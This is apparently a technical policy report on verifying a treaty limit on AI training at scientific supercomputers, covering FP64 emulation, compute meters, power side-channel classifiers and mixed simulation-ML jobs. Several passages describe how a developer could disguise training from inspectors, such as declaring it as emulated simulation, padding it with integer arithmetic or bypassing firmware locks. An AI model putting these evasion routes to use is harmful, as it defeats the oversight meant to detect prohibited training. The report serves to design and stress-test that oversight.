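A job that runs in FP64 is unlikely to be training a large language model. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) reports that an A100's matrix units are 16 times slower at FP64 than at FP16. A developer who trained in FP64 to disguise the work as physics would need about 16 times as many GPU-hours, which would show up in the centre's accounts.

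### How short numbers can give a long answer

In 2012 the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues proposed a way to multiply matrices accurately by splitting each number into shorter pieces. Programmers now use this *Ozaki scheme* for *FP64 emulation*, which obtains 64-bit accuracy from low-precision multiplications.

Suppose a matrix unit accepts only two-digit numbers but can add up longer results, and a program needs to compute 4837 × 2916 + 1205 × 3340. Matrix multiplication consists of many such sums of products.

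1. **Split.** The program cuts each number into a high and a low piece. 4837 becomes 48 and 37, 2916 becomes 29 and 16, 1205 becomes 12 and 05, and 3340 becomes 33 and 40.
2. **Multiply.** The matrix unit combines the pieces in all four ways, without rounding:
   - high × high: 48 × 29 + 12 × 33 = 1,788
   - high × low: 48 × 16 + 12 × 40 = 1,248
   - low × high: 37 × 29 + 5 × 33 = 1,238
   - low × low: 37 × 16 + 5 × 40 = 792
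3. **Add.** The program shifts each result to its proper place and adds them: 1,788 × 10,000 + (1,248 + 1,238) × 100 + 792 = 18,129,392, which is exactly right.

With real FP64 numbers, rounding occurs only in the last step. The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of pieces. For most matrix sizes, Mukunoki's FP8 version cuts each number into 11 pieces, so it needs 121 low-precision matrix products for each FP64 product. FP16 holds longer pieces and needs between 25 and 81 products, except for very large matrices. The FP8 version can still be faster, because the chip multiplies FP8 numbers twice as fast as FP16 numbers. On a consumer graphics card, it was faster than the FP16 version once the matrices had 8,192 rows and columns.

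A newer version, Ozaki scheme II, uses remainders instead of pieces. To multiply 23 by 17, for example, a program can divide both by 7, 11 and 13 and keep only the remainders:

| Divisor | Remainder of 23 | Remainder of 17 | Remainder of their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 11 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 13 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

The number 391 is the only one from 0 to 1,000 that leaves remainders of 6, 6 and 1, and it is the right answer. Larger numbers need more divisors, but the work grows in proportion to the number of divisors, not to its square.

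Matsuoka (2026), in *Ozaki 2.5*, sets out the count for FP8. Matsuoka directs the RIKEN computing centre in Kobe, Japan. The usual version has 12 divisors between 487 and 1,089. Their remainders are too long for FP8, so the program splits each into two pieces, and an algebraic shortcut reduces the four products of pieces to three. One further product estimates how large the inputs are:

3 × 12 + 1 = 37

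With 12 divisors, the result has about 55 significant bits, slightly more than FP64. Using 13 or 14 divisors increases accuracy and raises the number of products to 40 or 43. INT8 needs only 16 products, because the program can choose 15 smaller divisors whose remainders fit without splitting.

Hayashi and colleagues published the first FP4 versions in August 2026, after an earlier study had dismissed FP4 as too coarse for the job. The version that uses pieces takes 225 products, and the one that uses remainders takes 75. On a workstation card, the version with remainders roughly matched an existing FP8 program and beat it on the largest matrices tested.

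Emulation is part of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix arithmetic, which can automatically set the number of pieces needed for a given accuracy. Many scientific programs already call cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, so they can switch to emulation with little or no new code. A library update could therefore change a program's pattern of resource use while the program file stayed the same, which complicates checks against a saved pattern.

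A simulation might stop using the FP64 units altogether. Splitting and adding normally require some FP64 arithmetic, but Mukunoki replaced it with whole-number arithmetic and lost little speed.

### Chips with little FP64 hardware

Scientists have a growing incentive to use emulation. The next table gives speeds per chip, in trillions of operations per second, for three recent NVIDIA products. GB200 and GB300 are sold in racks of 72 chips, and each of their figures is the rack's rating divided by 72. Rubin is the generation after GB300.

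| Chip | FP64 hardware | INT8 | FP8 | FP64 by emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 40 | 5,000 | 5,000 | About 150 achieved on the similar B200 |
| GB300 | 1.4 | 167 | 5,000 | At most 135, as calculated by Matsuoka |
| Rubin | 33 | 250 | 17,500 | Up to 200, as announced by NVIDIA |

From GB200 to GB300, NVIDIA cut FP64 speed by 97 percent and INT8 speed by almost as much, while FP4 speed rose by half. By the ratings Mukunoki lists, a GB200 performs about 63 FP16 operations in the time it takes to do one FP64 operation, and a GB300 performs 1,800. (Mukunoki's text gives 125 for the GB200, apparently from a doubled rating that applies only to matrices with many zeros.) Rubin restores some FP64 hardware, but Hayashi and colleagues point out that this only returns FP64 to its 2022 level.

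The figures for emulation are less certain than those for the hardware. Matsuoka got 135 by dividing the FP8 speed by 37, which ignores all other overhead. The same division gives 473 for Rubin, more than twice what NVIDIA promises, and NVIDIA has not said which method or matrix size its figure is for. But even at a tenth of the calculated speed, emulation on a GB300 would still be far faster than the hardware figure.

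Emulation won't replace FP64 hardware everywhere. Agullo and colleagues consider it attractive mainly for large, dense matrix multiplications, which are common in quantum chemistry and materials science. It helps much less when a program spends most of its time fetching data, as four-fifths of the jobs on Perlmutter do. Emulating division, square roots and similar functions is also an open problem. A grid-based climate model will therefore keep using ordinary floating-point units, though perhaps not in FP64. A GB300 can perform only about one FP64 operation for every six bytes it reads from memory, whereas an A100 can perform about six for every byte. On a GB300, many programs that used to be limited by memory speed would be limited by the FP64 units instead, so their developers would have good reason to switch to FP32.

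### What a meter would record

Consider a meter that adds up all low-precision operations on a chip's matrix units and raises an alarm at 10^22, the Monitored Threshold. A quantum chemistry group runs a simulation that needs 10^22 FP64 matrix operations. The reading depends entirely on how the library multiplies:

| Method | Low-precision products per FP64 product | Meter reading |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 hardware | None | 0 |
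| INT8, remainders | 16 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| FP8, remainders | 37 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| FP4, remainders | 75 | 7.5 × 10^23 |
| FP8, pieces | 121 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| FP4, pieces | 225 | 2.3 × 10^24 |

With the 37-product method, the meter would show 37 times the Monitored Threshold. With either method based on pieces, the reading would pass the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. The group would not have broken the draft's rules, because a simulation is not a training run, but inspectors would have to investigate.

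Such alarms would be frequent. At Matsuoka's calculated speed, a single rack of 72 GB300s would set off the meter in less than eight hours and finish the whole simulation in 12 days. The same rack would need more than three years using its FP64 hardware, so giving up emulation would hardly be a practical way for the group to avoid the alarm.

The counting rule in Scher and colleagues' draft doesn't help because it doesn't let developers discount 8-bit operations. It would therefore count all 37 products of an emulated simulation, although together they do the work of one product.

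Inspectors could divide the reading by 37 for any job declared as emulation, but they would first have to confirm the declaration. Otherwise a developer could perform 3.7 × 10^23 operations of language model training and declare them as a 10^22-operation simulation.

Inspectors can check for disguised training by rerunning a short part of the job with FP64 emulation switched off. A real simulation would produce nearly the same results, much more slowly, and its activity would move to the FP64 units. A disguised training program uses low-precision multiplication directly, so its activity would stay on the low-precision units. On a GB300 the rerun could be about 100 times slower, so the sample would have to be limited to a few seconds or minutes. Inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves.

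Emulation may also be recognizable from high matrix activity combined with a lot of whole-number arithmetic. Before multiplying with the FP8 method, a chip has to turn every FP64 number into remainders. Matsuoka estimates that this takes about 16 whole-number instructions per divisor, or 192 for each number that enters the calculation, while converting a number for FP8 training takes only a few. Nobody appears to have tested this combination as a way to identify jobs, and the pattern may not last. Matsuoka aims to reduce the computation needed for conversion, partly by moving it to the matrix units, and suggests that future hardware could convert numbers while copying them. A developer could also disguise a training program by adding unnecessary whole-number arithmetic, though this would slow it somewhat.

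### A treaty limit on precision

Article VII.4(c) of the MIRI draft would let the agreement's technical body restrict the precision of chip operations "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads". A version on the website If Anyone Builds It contains the same clause. Neither version specifies which formats inspectors would restrict. Presumably, a machine reserved for simulation would lose its lower-precision formats and keep FP64.

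This would slow training a great deal, but not by enough on some machines. The table shows how long a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take at 40 percent efficiency. It uses NVIDIA's FP64 rating of 67 TFLOP/s for the chips in Alps. The last row is a hypothetical machine.

| Machine | With 16-bit numbers | With FP64 only |
|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter | 13 days | 7 months |
| Alps | 2.7 days | 40 days |
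| 10,000 GB300s | 28 hours | 5.7 years |

In practice FP64 training would take longer still, because the parameters would take up four times as much memory as in a 16-bit format. The extra time would give inspectors a better chance of noticing a prohibited run on Perlmutter or Alps, but it would not prevent one. Alps could pass the Monitored Threshold in about ten hours.

Only the GB300 machine would be practically useless for large training runs, and it would be nearly useless for simulation too. Without short formats it could not emulate FP64, which would leave each chip with 1.4 TFLOP/s, about a seventh of what the ordinary FP64 units of a six-year-old A100 can do. Chemistry codes that depend on large matrix multiplications could run almost 100 times slower than with emulation. The restriction would most affect the newest machines, where scientists rely most on emulation.

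Restricting short number formats would also stop or slow much of the AI work that an exemption is meant to protect. Small protein models, surrogate models trained on simulation output and trained models such as AlphaFold mostly use these formats. A centre could keep separate partitions for simulation and AI, as CSCS does on Alps, and restrict short formats only on the simulation partition. But projects that alternate between simulation and training would have to move their data back and forth.

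Inspectors could not soften the rule by banning only some short formats. Hayashi and colleagues show that a program can reproduce an INT8 multiplication exactly from nine FP4 ones. On a GB300, this would in theory be ten times faster than using the chip's own INT8 hardware, so banning INT8 but allowing FP4 would have no effect on that chip. Any short format left available for emulation would also be available for training.

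Current chips are also not designed for such a restriction. NVIDIA's standard management tools let a centre limit a chip's power and clock speed, but they have no documented switch for individual number formats. Staff could remove the low-precision functions from cuBLAS, but users can write their own. A government that controlled the centre could also restore the removed ones.

A lock in the chip's firmware would be stronger, but it could still be bypassed. In 2021 NVIDIA sold graphics cards that detected one kind of cryptocurrency mining and halved its speed. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model, and by the following year miners had software that restored full speed on most of the others. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, so they want inspectors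 on site.

Manufacturers could permanently disable the short formats in the factory, or design a chip with fast FP64 and no low-precision matrix units. Inspectors could then check the chip model once and seal the machine, as they might with a partition that has no accelerators. Such a chip would suit chemistry and climate codes well, but it would take years to develop, and the market has been moving towards low-precision hardware. Negotiators would have to persuade a manufacturer to build it for scientific centres alone, or pay for it themselves.

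## Telling training from non-AI work by measuring the chips

Readings from the counters for number formats, like a centre's other records, pass through software that the operator controls. An inspector who distrusts the operator would therefore prefer a separate sensor on the power supply, whose readings the operator's software cannot alter.

The inspector could learn little from total electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that it gives only a loose bound on the amount of computing, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Studies of how power rises and falls over time are more promising.

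### What training looks like from outside

A training program repeats the same step many thousands of times. On a machine with many chips, each step has four parts:

1. **Forward pass.** The model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. The chips calculate hard and draw a lot of power.
2. **Backward pass.** The program works out how each parameter should change. Power stays high.
3. **Exchange.** The chips combine their results. Many calculating units wait, so power falls.
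4. **Parameter update.** Each chip adjusts its parameters. The speed of memory limits this part, so it draws less power than the two passes.

Inference consists only of forward passes. A simulation has no backward pass or parameter update, but it may have a regular cycle similar to training's if its nodes alternate between calculating and exchanging results, as they do in a climate code. A regular cycle therefore doesn't prove that a job is training.

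### Sorting one chip's work into three classes

Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp tested whether the details of the pattern are enough. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, published in September 2026, they clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings per second.

The AI traces came from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each model 10 times during inference and 10 times in each of three common kinds of training, which gave 170 inference traces and 510 training traces. The other 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, also recorded 10 times each.

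| Kind of non-AI workload | What ran | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Two 16-bit formats, 8-bit whole numbers, tall matrices | 4 |
| Fourier transforms | Complex and real numbers | 2 |
| Sparse matrices | Multiplication of a mostly empty matrix by a vector | 1 |
| Operations common in neural networks | Convolution, softmax, layer normalisation | 3 |
| Sorting and summing | Sort, largest values, histogram, sum, running total | 5 |
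| Moving data | Transpose, copy, random reads, random writes, transfer from the host computer | 5 |
| Other tests | Element-by-element arithmetic, random numbers, cache stress, competing memory updates | 4 |
| Idle | Nothing | 1 |

None of the 25 workloads is a production science code. The Fourier transforms and the sparse multiplication are typical building blocks of such codes, and chemistry programs multiply many matrices, though usually in FP64. But each workload ran one operation in a continuous loop, while a real simulation switches between many operations, waits for other nodes and writes files.

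Gargiulo and Kulp reduced each trace to 30 statistics, mostly about how the signal's power was spread across frequencies. They used one random forest to classify traces as AI or non-AI work, and a second to classify the AI work as training or inference. On language models left out of the forests' training data, the method was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always answering "training". The parameter update was the clearest sign of training.

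They also report a macro F1 of 0.955, the plain average of the F-scores for the three classes:

macro F1 = (F for training + F for inference + F for non-AI work) ÷ 3

A scientific centre mainly needs to know how often the method mistakes non-AI work for training, and neither average shows this. An accuracy of just under 97 percent means about 32 wrong answers in 930. Both averages are consistent with all 32 being inference traces labelled as training, which would mean no mistakes on non-AI work. They are also consistent with all 32 being non-AI traces, about 12 labelled as training and 20 as inference, which would mean the method misjudged one non-AI trace in eight.

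*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) partly repeated the analysis on the same recordings, using 25 statistics and about a fiftieth of the readings, and got weaker results, with an accuracy of 91 percent and a macro F1 of 0.891. The lower sampling rate probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Gargiulo and Kulp still reached about 95 percent at a similar rate.

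### Ordinary telemetry from nine kinds of chip

A centre that inspectors trust could use the chips' own readings instead of a probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) uses nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. The study covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, with up to eight GPUs in one computer. Rahman works at MIRI, which also published the draft agreement.

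Their classifier labelled each 30-second window only as training or not training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, found 98.9 percent of the training windows, and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the other windows as training. In tests that used only undisguised work and kept whole programs out of the classifier's training data, average accuracy was 97.6 percent. Accuracy was above 99 percent for each GPU model left out of its training data, although the same programs had run on other GPU models.

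The 3.06 percent false-alarm rate again combines inference with non-AI work. Of the 537 runs without training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work. Only 65 of the 185 were scientific, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of bodies that attract one another. The rest included cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. If runs were equally long and every false alarm came from a scientific run, the classifier would have mistaken about a quarter of the scientific work for training. The true share may be much lower, but the average doesn't rule out one that high.

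Rahman and Tajdari showed that slow readings can contain enough information, which matters because sampling once a second takes far fewer resources than recording millions of readings. But their method depends on counters that the operator cannot falsify. They say this would need a protected way to read the counters, a digital signature on the data, and proof that nobody has changed the monitoring software.

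An outside meter could provide a rough check on the power a GPU reports. In a test on one desktop computer, the GPU's reported power closely tracked readings from a household smart plug for ordinary programs, with a correlation of about 0.9.

### Does the work match its declaration?

Both classifiers can only assign a workload to one of the classes they have learned. An inspector who has a declaration can instead check whether the workload matches it, which requires recordings of the declared work but no examples of AI training.

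In November 2026, Kimpson tested this second approach, again on one H200 with a current probe. The declared work was generating text with a small language model, processing users' prompts, and idling. His program learned what the current looked like during this work and flagged any five-second window that looked unusual. An alarm began when the program had flagged three of five overlapping windows. For comparison, he trained a classifier on labelled examples of training, inference and non-AI work from the same chip.

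The table shows what happened on a separate test day.

| Work on the chip | Time observed | Classifier | Check against the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared text generation | 28 minutes | 3 false alarms | No alarms |
| Declared idling | 8.4 hours | No alarms | 1 false alarm |
| Undeclared non-AI work | 57 minutes | No alarms | In alarm 99.8 percent of the time |
| Undeclared training | 188 short periods | All detected | All detected |

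This table separates the errors that the other studies combine. The classifier sometimes labeled inference as training but never labeled non-AI work that way. This is encouraging for scientific users, although the non-AI work again consisted of matrix multiplication and other test loops.

The check against the declaration raised its alarm a median of three seconds after training began. As intended, it also flagged almost all the undeclared non-AI work. Its scores for training and non-AI work fell in the same narrow range, so an alarm shows only that the work doesn't match the declaration. Inspectors could combine the two methods by first investigating jobs that failed the check and that the classifier labeled as training.

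No false alarms occurred in 28 minutes of text generation, but that is too short a time to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour. The language model was also small, at 168 million parameters, and the declaration covered just three activities.

The accuracy of a declaration check also depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the references, the check flagged every window of it. When the references came from a few minutes of text generation on one day, the check flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. A faulty reference can also cause the check to miss training without raising any false alarms, so he recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and test the monitor with training they arrange themselves. He compares the problem to checking a nuclear warhead against a template, where inspectors must first establish that the template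 is authentic.

This approach would suit the invented battery project, because inspectors could record the first few of its 59 similar simulation jobs and compare the rest with them. A group that changes its program every day would constantly set off alarms.

These methods still caught most disguised training in tests but did much worse in some cases, so their error rates in ordinary tests don't show how well they would work against a determined government.

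### From one card to a shared supercomputer

The single-card experiments left out the exchange of data between chips, which should be the easiest part of a large training run to see. On one A100, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4 percent. When many chips pause together, their power may drop by around 30 percent. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated how these drops would appear in readings from a meter on the building's electricity supply. When the meter took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96 percent of the training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

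That result comes entirely from artificial data, and the simulated building suited the method because one large job, either training or inference, accounted for 90 percent of the AI workload's peak power. A shared supercomputer runs many jobs at once, so a meter on each rack would probably work better. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that a non-AI program with a similar cycle would trigger their detector. Permitted training would trigger it too, because the rhythm doesn't show how large a run is. At a scientific centre, inspectors would have to compare each alarm with the scheduler's records to find the job responsible and its GPU-hours.

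Real science codes can also share some power characteristics with AI. In tests on AMD's MI300X, Jain and colleagues grouped programs by how often they reached different power levels. On one input, the hydrodynamics code LULESH fell into the same broad group as language model training, but on a larger input it fell into a different group. The molecular simulator LAMMPS shared a group with some language model inference. The groups ignore the order in which power rises and falls, so a classifier that uses this order might still tell these programs apart. But because LULESH changed groups with its input, a reference recorded on one input may not fit another.

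Researchers could test the classifiers on production codes without waiting for new sensors. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) uses records of real GPU jobs on Perlmutter, including 134 with LAMMPS and 267 with the climate model E3SM, to predict how much power such jobs need. Similar records could show how often a classifier mistakes a climate model for training. The test should also include simulations that use FP64 emulation, because these simulations keep the same matrix units busy as AI does.

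The hardware at many centres differs from the cards in these studies. Frontier and LUMI use AMD accelerators, which neither the supply-current studies nor the telemetry study tested. On Alps, a meter on a module's supply would record the CPU and GPU together, which could hide useful patterns. For example, the materials code LSMS does most of its work on the CPU and uses the GPU in bursts. A meter on a separate GPU would show long quiet periods between the bursts, but on a combined module the CPU's activity would partly mask them.

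Sharing causes a similar problem. Several small jobs may run on one node, and some GPUs can be divided between users, so a power meter records the combined power use of all the jobs. Monfared and colleagues note that dividing a GPU also makes it hard to attribute its use to a particular user. Sharing matters less for large training runs, which normally occupy whole nodes.

Cost depends mainly on how many chips need a sensor. If a probe and its recording equipment cost $1,000 per chip, an assumed figure, equipping all 7,168 accelerators on Perlmutter would cost about $7 million. At the rate Kimpson used, they would produce about 250 terabytes of readings a day. But inspectors looking for large runs could measure a sample. A training run on 256 of Perlmutter's 1,792 accelerated nodes occupies one-seventh of them. The chance that *n* randomly placed probes, each on a different node, would all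 miss it is about:

(6 ÷ 7)^n

With 30 probes, this is about 1 percent, as long as the centre assigns jobs without regard to the probes. The sensors would still need a suitable place. The H200 in these experiments was a separate card with its own power cable, but many supercomputers mount several accelerators on one board.

Detailed measurements could also expose more than a verifier needs to know. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text. A company using a public supercomputer could reasonably object to a permanent recording at 10 million readings per second. The risk is smaller for open climate research, but the readings might still reveal which program a group runs and when it changes its method.

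Inspectors could reduce this risk by keeping only the statistics they use. Kimpson's check needs 25 numbers for every five seconds, instead of a million readings. A sealed device at the centre could calculate these numbers and delete the original signal. Both sides would have to trust the device, and inspectors could not re-examine the full recording after an alarm. The centre could instead keep an encrypted copy of the recording for a limited time, to be opened only if both sides agreed.

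## Classifying work that combines simulation and machine learning

Many scientific projects run simulations and train models in the same job, sometimes at the same time on neighbouring nodes. An inspector who finds training in such a job still has to decide how much of the job to count and which limit to count it against.

Researchers usually sort this work by its goal. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of the field, separates pipelines that mainly produce or apply a model from workflows that use a model inside a larger scientific process, for example to choose the next simulation. An agreement on training needs a different way to sort it, because a project that aims to find a better battery material may still train a model.

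### Four kinds of mixed project

A *surrogate model* learns to imitate a simulation from its output. Von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025) describe the usual steps in *Towards Experiment Execution in Support of Community Benchmark Workflows for HPC*. Researchers run the simulation with many inputs, collect the results into a dataset, train a model on it, and use the model in place of a slow part of the simulation or all of it. This can save a lot of time. *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (2026) cites a surrogate, trained on 4,804 simulation configurations, that produces a result in about a quarter of a second, compared with about 12 hours for the simulation.

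In *The Recycler*, Rao, Berrill and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate model on the Frontier supercomputer while the simulations that supplied its data were still running. The simulations show how a laser pulse travelling through a plasma accelerates electrons. Each simulation occupies four nodes and sends its electric fields, magnetic fields and currents over the network to one training process. That process mixes new data with a random selection of older data, because a model trained only on the latest simulation would become less accurate on earlier ones. When a simulation ends, a supervising program starts another with different laser settings. Saving all the data to disk instead would have taken 138 terabytes per simulation.

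Eight training processes share one node and receive data from 32 simulation nodes, so training uses about 3 percent of the nodes. The largest job ran 256 simulations on 1,056 nodes, 32 of which were for training. Within its five-hour limit, the whole job could have performed at most 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP at the chips' 16-bit peak, about three times the Monitored Threshold. The training nodes could have performed at most 8.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. Rao and colleagues repeatedly call the result a "frontier model", although its main network has two layers and probably a few tens of millions of parameters. An inspector who searched project descriptions for that phrase would examine this project unnecessarily.

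In other projects, a model steers the simulations and the researchers retrain it as they go. Yan, Hudson and colleagues (2025), in *MOFA*, used this method to look for metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals that can capture carbon dioxide. Their workflow runs the following steps in a loop, with all of them active at once on different processors:

1. A generative model proposes linkers, the organic molecules that join a framework's metal parts.
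2. Conventional programs discard unusable linkers and assemble the rest into frameworks.
3. Simulations test whether each framework is stable, and quantum chemistry programs refine the best ones.
4. A further simulation estimates how much carbon dioxide each of these can hold.
5. A training program updates the generative model with the linkers from the most successful frameworks.

The largest run used 1,800 A100s for three hours and produced 114 promising frameworks an hour. Proposing a linker took 0.37 seconds on one GPU, while a stability test took over three minutes on half a GPU. Even if every GPU had trained at peak speed for the full three hours, the total would have been 6.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the Monitored Threshold, so an inspector wouldn't need to know what share of the computing went to training.

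The AI share also depends on whether all processors are counted or only GPUs. *Steering an Active Learning Workflow Towards Novel Materials Discovery via Queue Prioritization* (2025) describes a small version of this search. The workflow used 48 CPUs for simulation, one to assemble frameworks, one to retrain and run a model that sets priorities, and a single GPU to fine-tune and run the generative model. AI work therefore used about 4 percent of the processors, including the only GPU.

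Some physics codes contain neural networks. NeuralGCM, a weather and climate model that Google researchers published in 2024, calculates large-scale air movements from conventional equations and uses neural networks for small-scale processes such as cloud formation. To train it, the developers ran short forecasts on Google's own AI chips and compared them with records of past weather. They then traced the errors back through both the equations and the networks to work out how to adjust each weight. Because every training step includes the equations, nearly all the computing used to produce the finished model counts as training. Running a forecast with the finished model involves no training.

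A *scientific foundation model* is a large model that researchers train on broad data from one field and then adapt to particular tasks. *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes one, developed on the Frontier supercomputer, that adds detail to coarse weather and climate maps. The team trained it on pairs of coarse and fine maps, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, then fine-tuned it on American data and tested it on satellite rainfall records. The data already existed, so all the computing apart from testing went into training.

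In a speed test, Wang and colleagues ran a 10-billion-parameter version on 4,096 nodes and reached 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, 29 percent of the 16-bit peak. At that speed, a training run would pass the Monitored Threshold in 93 minutes and the Strict Threshold in 6.4 days. However, their fine-tuning results cover only the versions with 9.5 million and 126 million parameters. The published speeds imply that one pass through the main ERA5 dataset takes about 3.3 × 10^17 FLOP for the smallest version, which would need 30,000 passes to reach the Monitored Threshold. If the compute per pass grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the largest version would reach that threshold in 28 passes.

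Inspectors should also check how a project counts its GPUs. Wang and colleagues count eight per Frontier node, because each of the four accelerators contains two processors, while Rao and colleagues count four. A ceiling calculated from GPU-hours could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

### Hard cases for the definition

The MIRI draft counts any process that optimises an AI's parameters as a training run, whatever its purpose. So all four projects include training, but other cases are harder to classify.

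Weather forecasters use a procedure that closely resembles training a neural network. Before each forecast, they estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere, including places without instruments. In a common method called 4D-Var, a program runs the weather model forward over several hours and compares the result with observations. It then works backward to find how each starting value contributed to the error, adjusts those values and repeats. Training involves the same kind of steps, so the two might look alike in a chip's power use. None of the non-AI programs that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded worked this way.

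Under the draft, 4D-Var is not a training run, because it adjusts temperatures, winds and humidity at one moment, not an AI's parameters. This holds even if the forecasters use a trained neural network as the weather model, as long as its weights stay fixed. 4D-Var would count as training if they also updated the weights, or if negotiators defined training as any use of gradients to fit a model to data.

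The draft's separate definition of AI includes systems that "can learn from experience and improve performance", and a lawyer might argue that this describes a forecasting system that takes in new observations every few hours. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad. The draft would settle the question by stating that adjusting the state of a simulated physical system is not training.

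Training a code like NeuralGCM does count as a training run, because it changes neural network weights. The same step can also tune ordinary physical constants, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain. Tuning only those constants would not be a training run, but the draft applies to the whole process once it includes weights. The operations used to solve the equations would then count too, although they would not in an ordinary climate model.

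Negotiators could change this by counting only the operations inside the neural networks. That would be fairer to climate scientists, but inspectors would have to decide which operations belonged to the physics simulation, and a developer could describe part of a language model as an equation solver. Counting all operations and setting a higher limit for scientific models would be safer.

Fine-tuning a language model on laboratory data is also a training run. The model starts with general abilities, though the data may be narrow. By the usual rule, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens of laboratory notes takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so it would need no approval. The work would need approval above 24 billion tokens and would exceed the limit on post-training above 238 billion.

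These figures cover only the new computation. If negotiators also counted the computation used to train the original model, an hour of fine-tuning Apertus 70B would violate the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the Strict Threshold by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the draft is meant only to prevent large modifications. A laboratory can also avoid training by putting its notes into the model's prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

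The generative model in MOFA started from DiffLinker, an existing model for drug discovery. If DiffLinker predated the agreement, the draft would treat all the retraining as post-training, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24. If such a project grew beyond 10^22 FLOP, the model clause proposed earlier would also exclude it, because the clause accepts training as scientific only when the model starts untrained. That requirement keeps out disguised language models, but it also rules out starting from a model trained only on molecules. The clause should also accept a starting model that itself met the conditions.

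Repeated retraining also makes it hard to say when a training run ends. Most of Rao and colleagues' jobs continued training the model saved by the previous job, and they eventually want the model to choose new simulations and learn from them continuously. Inspectors would have to keep a running total for each model, because a project could otherwise stay below the threshold in every job but exceed it over a year.

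### A job of one million GPU-hours

Suppose an engineering group receives one million H100-hours to simulate airflow around aircraft wings and uses 4 percent of them to train a new surrogate model on the results. The project's classification depends on what inspectors count.

| What inspectors count | H100-hours | FLOP at 16-bit peak | FLOP at 40 percent efficiency | Result under the MIRI draft |
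|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole job | 1,000,000 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Only the training | 40,000 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 5.7 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |

Counting the whole job would ban the project because of its 960,000 hours of simulation, even though the draft does not restrict simulation. If inspectors count only the training, the group may not need approval, because the training would reach 10^22 FLOP only if it ran at 7 percent of peak speed or more, and Lucie's developers averaged about 5 percent.

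To count only the training, inspectors need to know where it ran. This is fairly easy for a project like the Recycler, which trains on its own nodes as a separate step of the job. Rao and colleagues had planned to use separate jobs, but Frontier's network doesn't allow fast direct connections between jobs, and the scheduler can't guarantee that two jobs will run at the same time. An agreement should therefore require separate nodes and separately recorded steps, not separate jobs.

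MOFA would be harder to divide. Its workflow software assigns tasks to processors as they become free, so a GPU can switch between simulation and AI many times. The scheduler records one large job, and only the workflow software's log can show which GPU did what. Because the researchers control that log, inspectors would need to compare it with the centre's own GPU readings. Number formats may not help tell the two apart, since the Recycler trains in FP32, which many simulations also use.

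Inspectors also have to check that the declared training explains the hours. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026), a physics study that trained small models on a cluster at the University of Bonn, gives a convenient formula:

training time = time per step × (training examples ÷ batch size) × passes through the data

The batch size is the number of examples the program processes in each step. In the Bonn study, steps of 11 to 13 milliseconds added up to four to six hours. The engineering group might declare 720,000 steps of half a second each on 400 H100s, which comes to 100 hours, or 40,000 GPU-hours. An inspector could time a few hundred steps on the same hardware. If each took a tenth of a second, the training would account for only 8,000 GPU-hours, and the group would have to explain the other 32,000.

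Inspectors would find it hardest to establish that the remaining 96 percent of the job involved no training. At 40 percent efficiency, a hidden training run would need about 700,000 H100-hours to reach the Strict Threshold, or nearly three-quarters of the simulation time. Inspectors who reran a few parts of the simulation would probably notice. But a hidden run of 10^22 FLOP would need only about 7,000 H100-hours, or 0.7 percent of the simulation time, and a few checks could easily miss it.

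If a group can't provide this evidence, inspectors should count the whole job. This rule is harsh, but it gives researchers a reason to run training on separate nodes. A short run like MOFA's would need no approval even if the whole job were counted.

### Should narrow models have lighter rules?

The case for lighter rules is that a narrow model can do very little outside its field. ORBIT-2 turns coarse weather maps into finer ones, and more training would improve the maps without teaching the model to write software. Scher and colleagues themselves want to allow safe, narrow models. Approval also takes time. If a search like MOFA's grew large enough to need approval, even the model clause's 30-day deadline could be far longer than the run.

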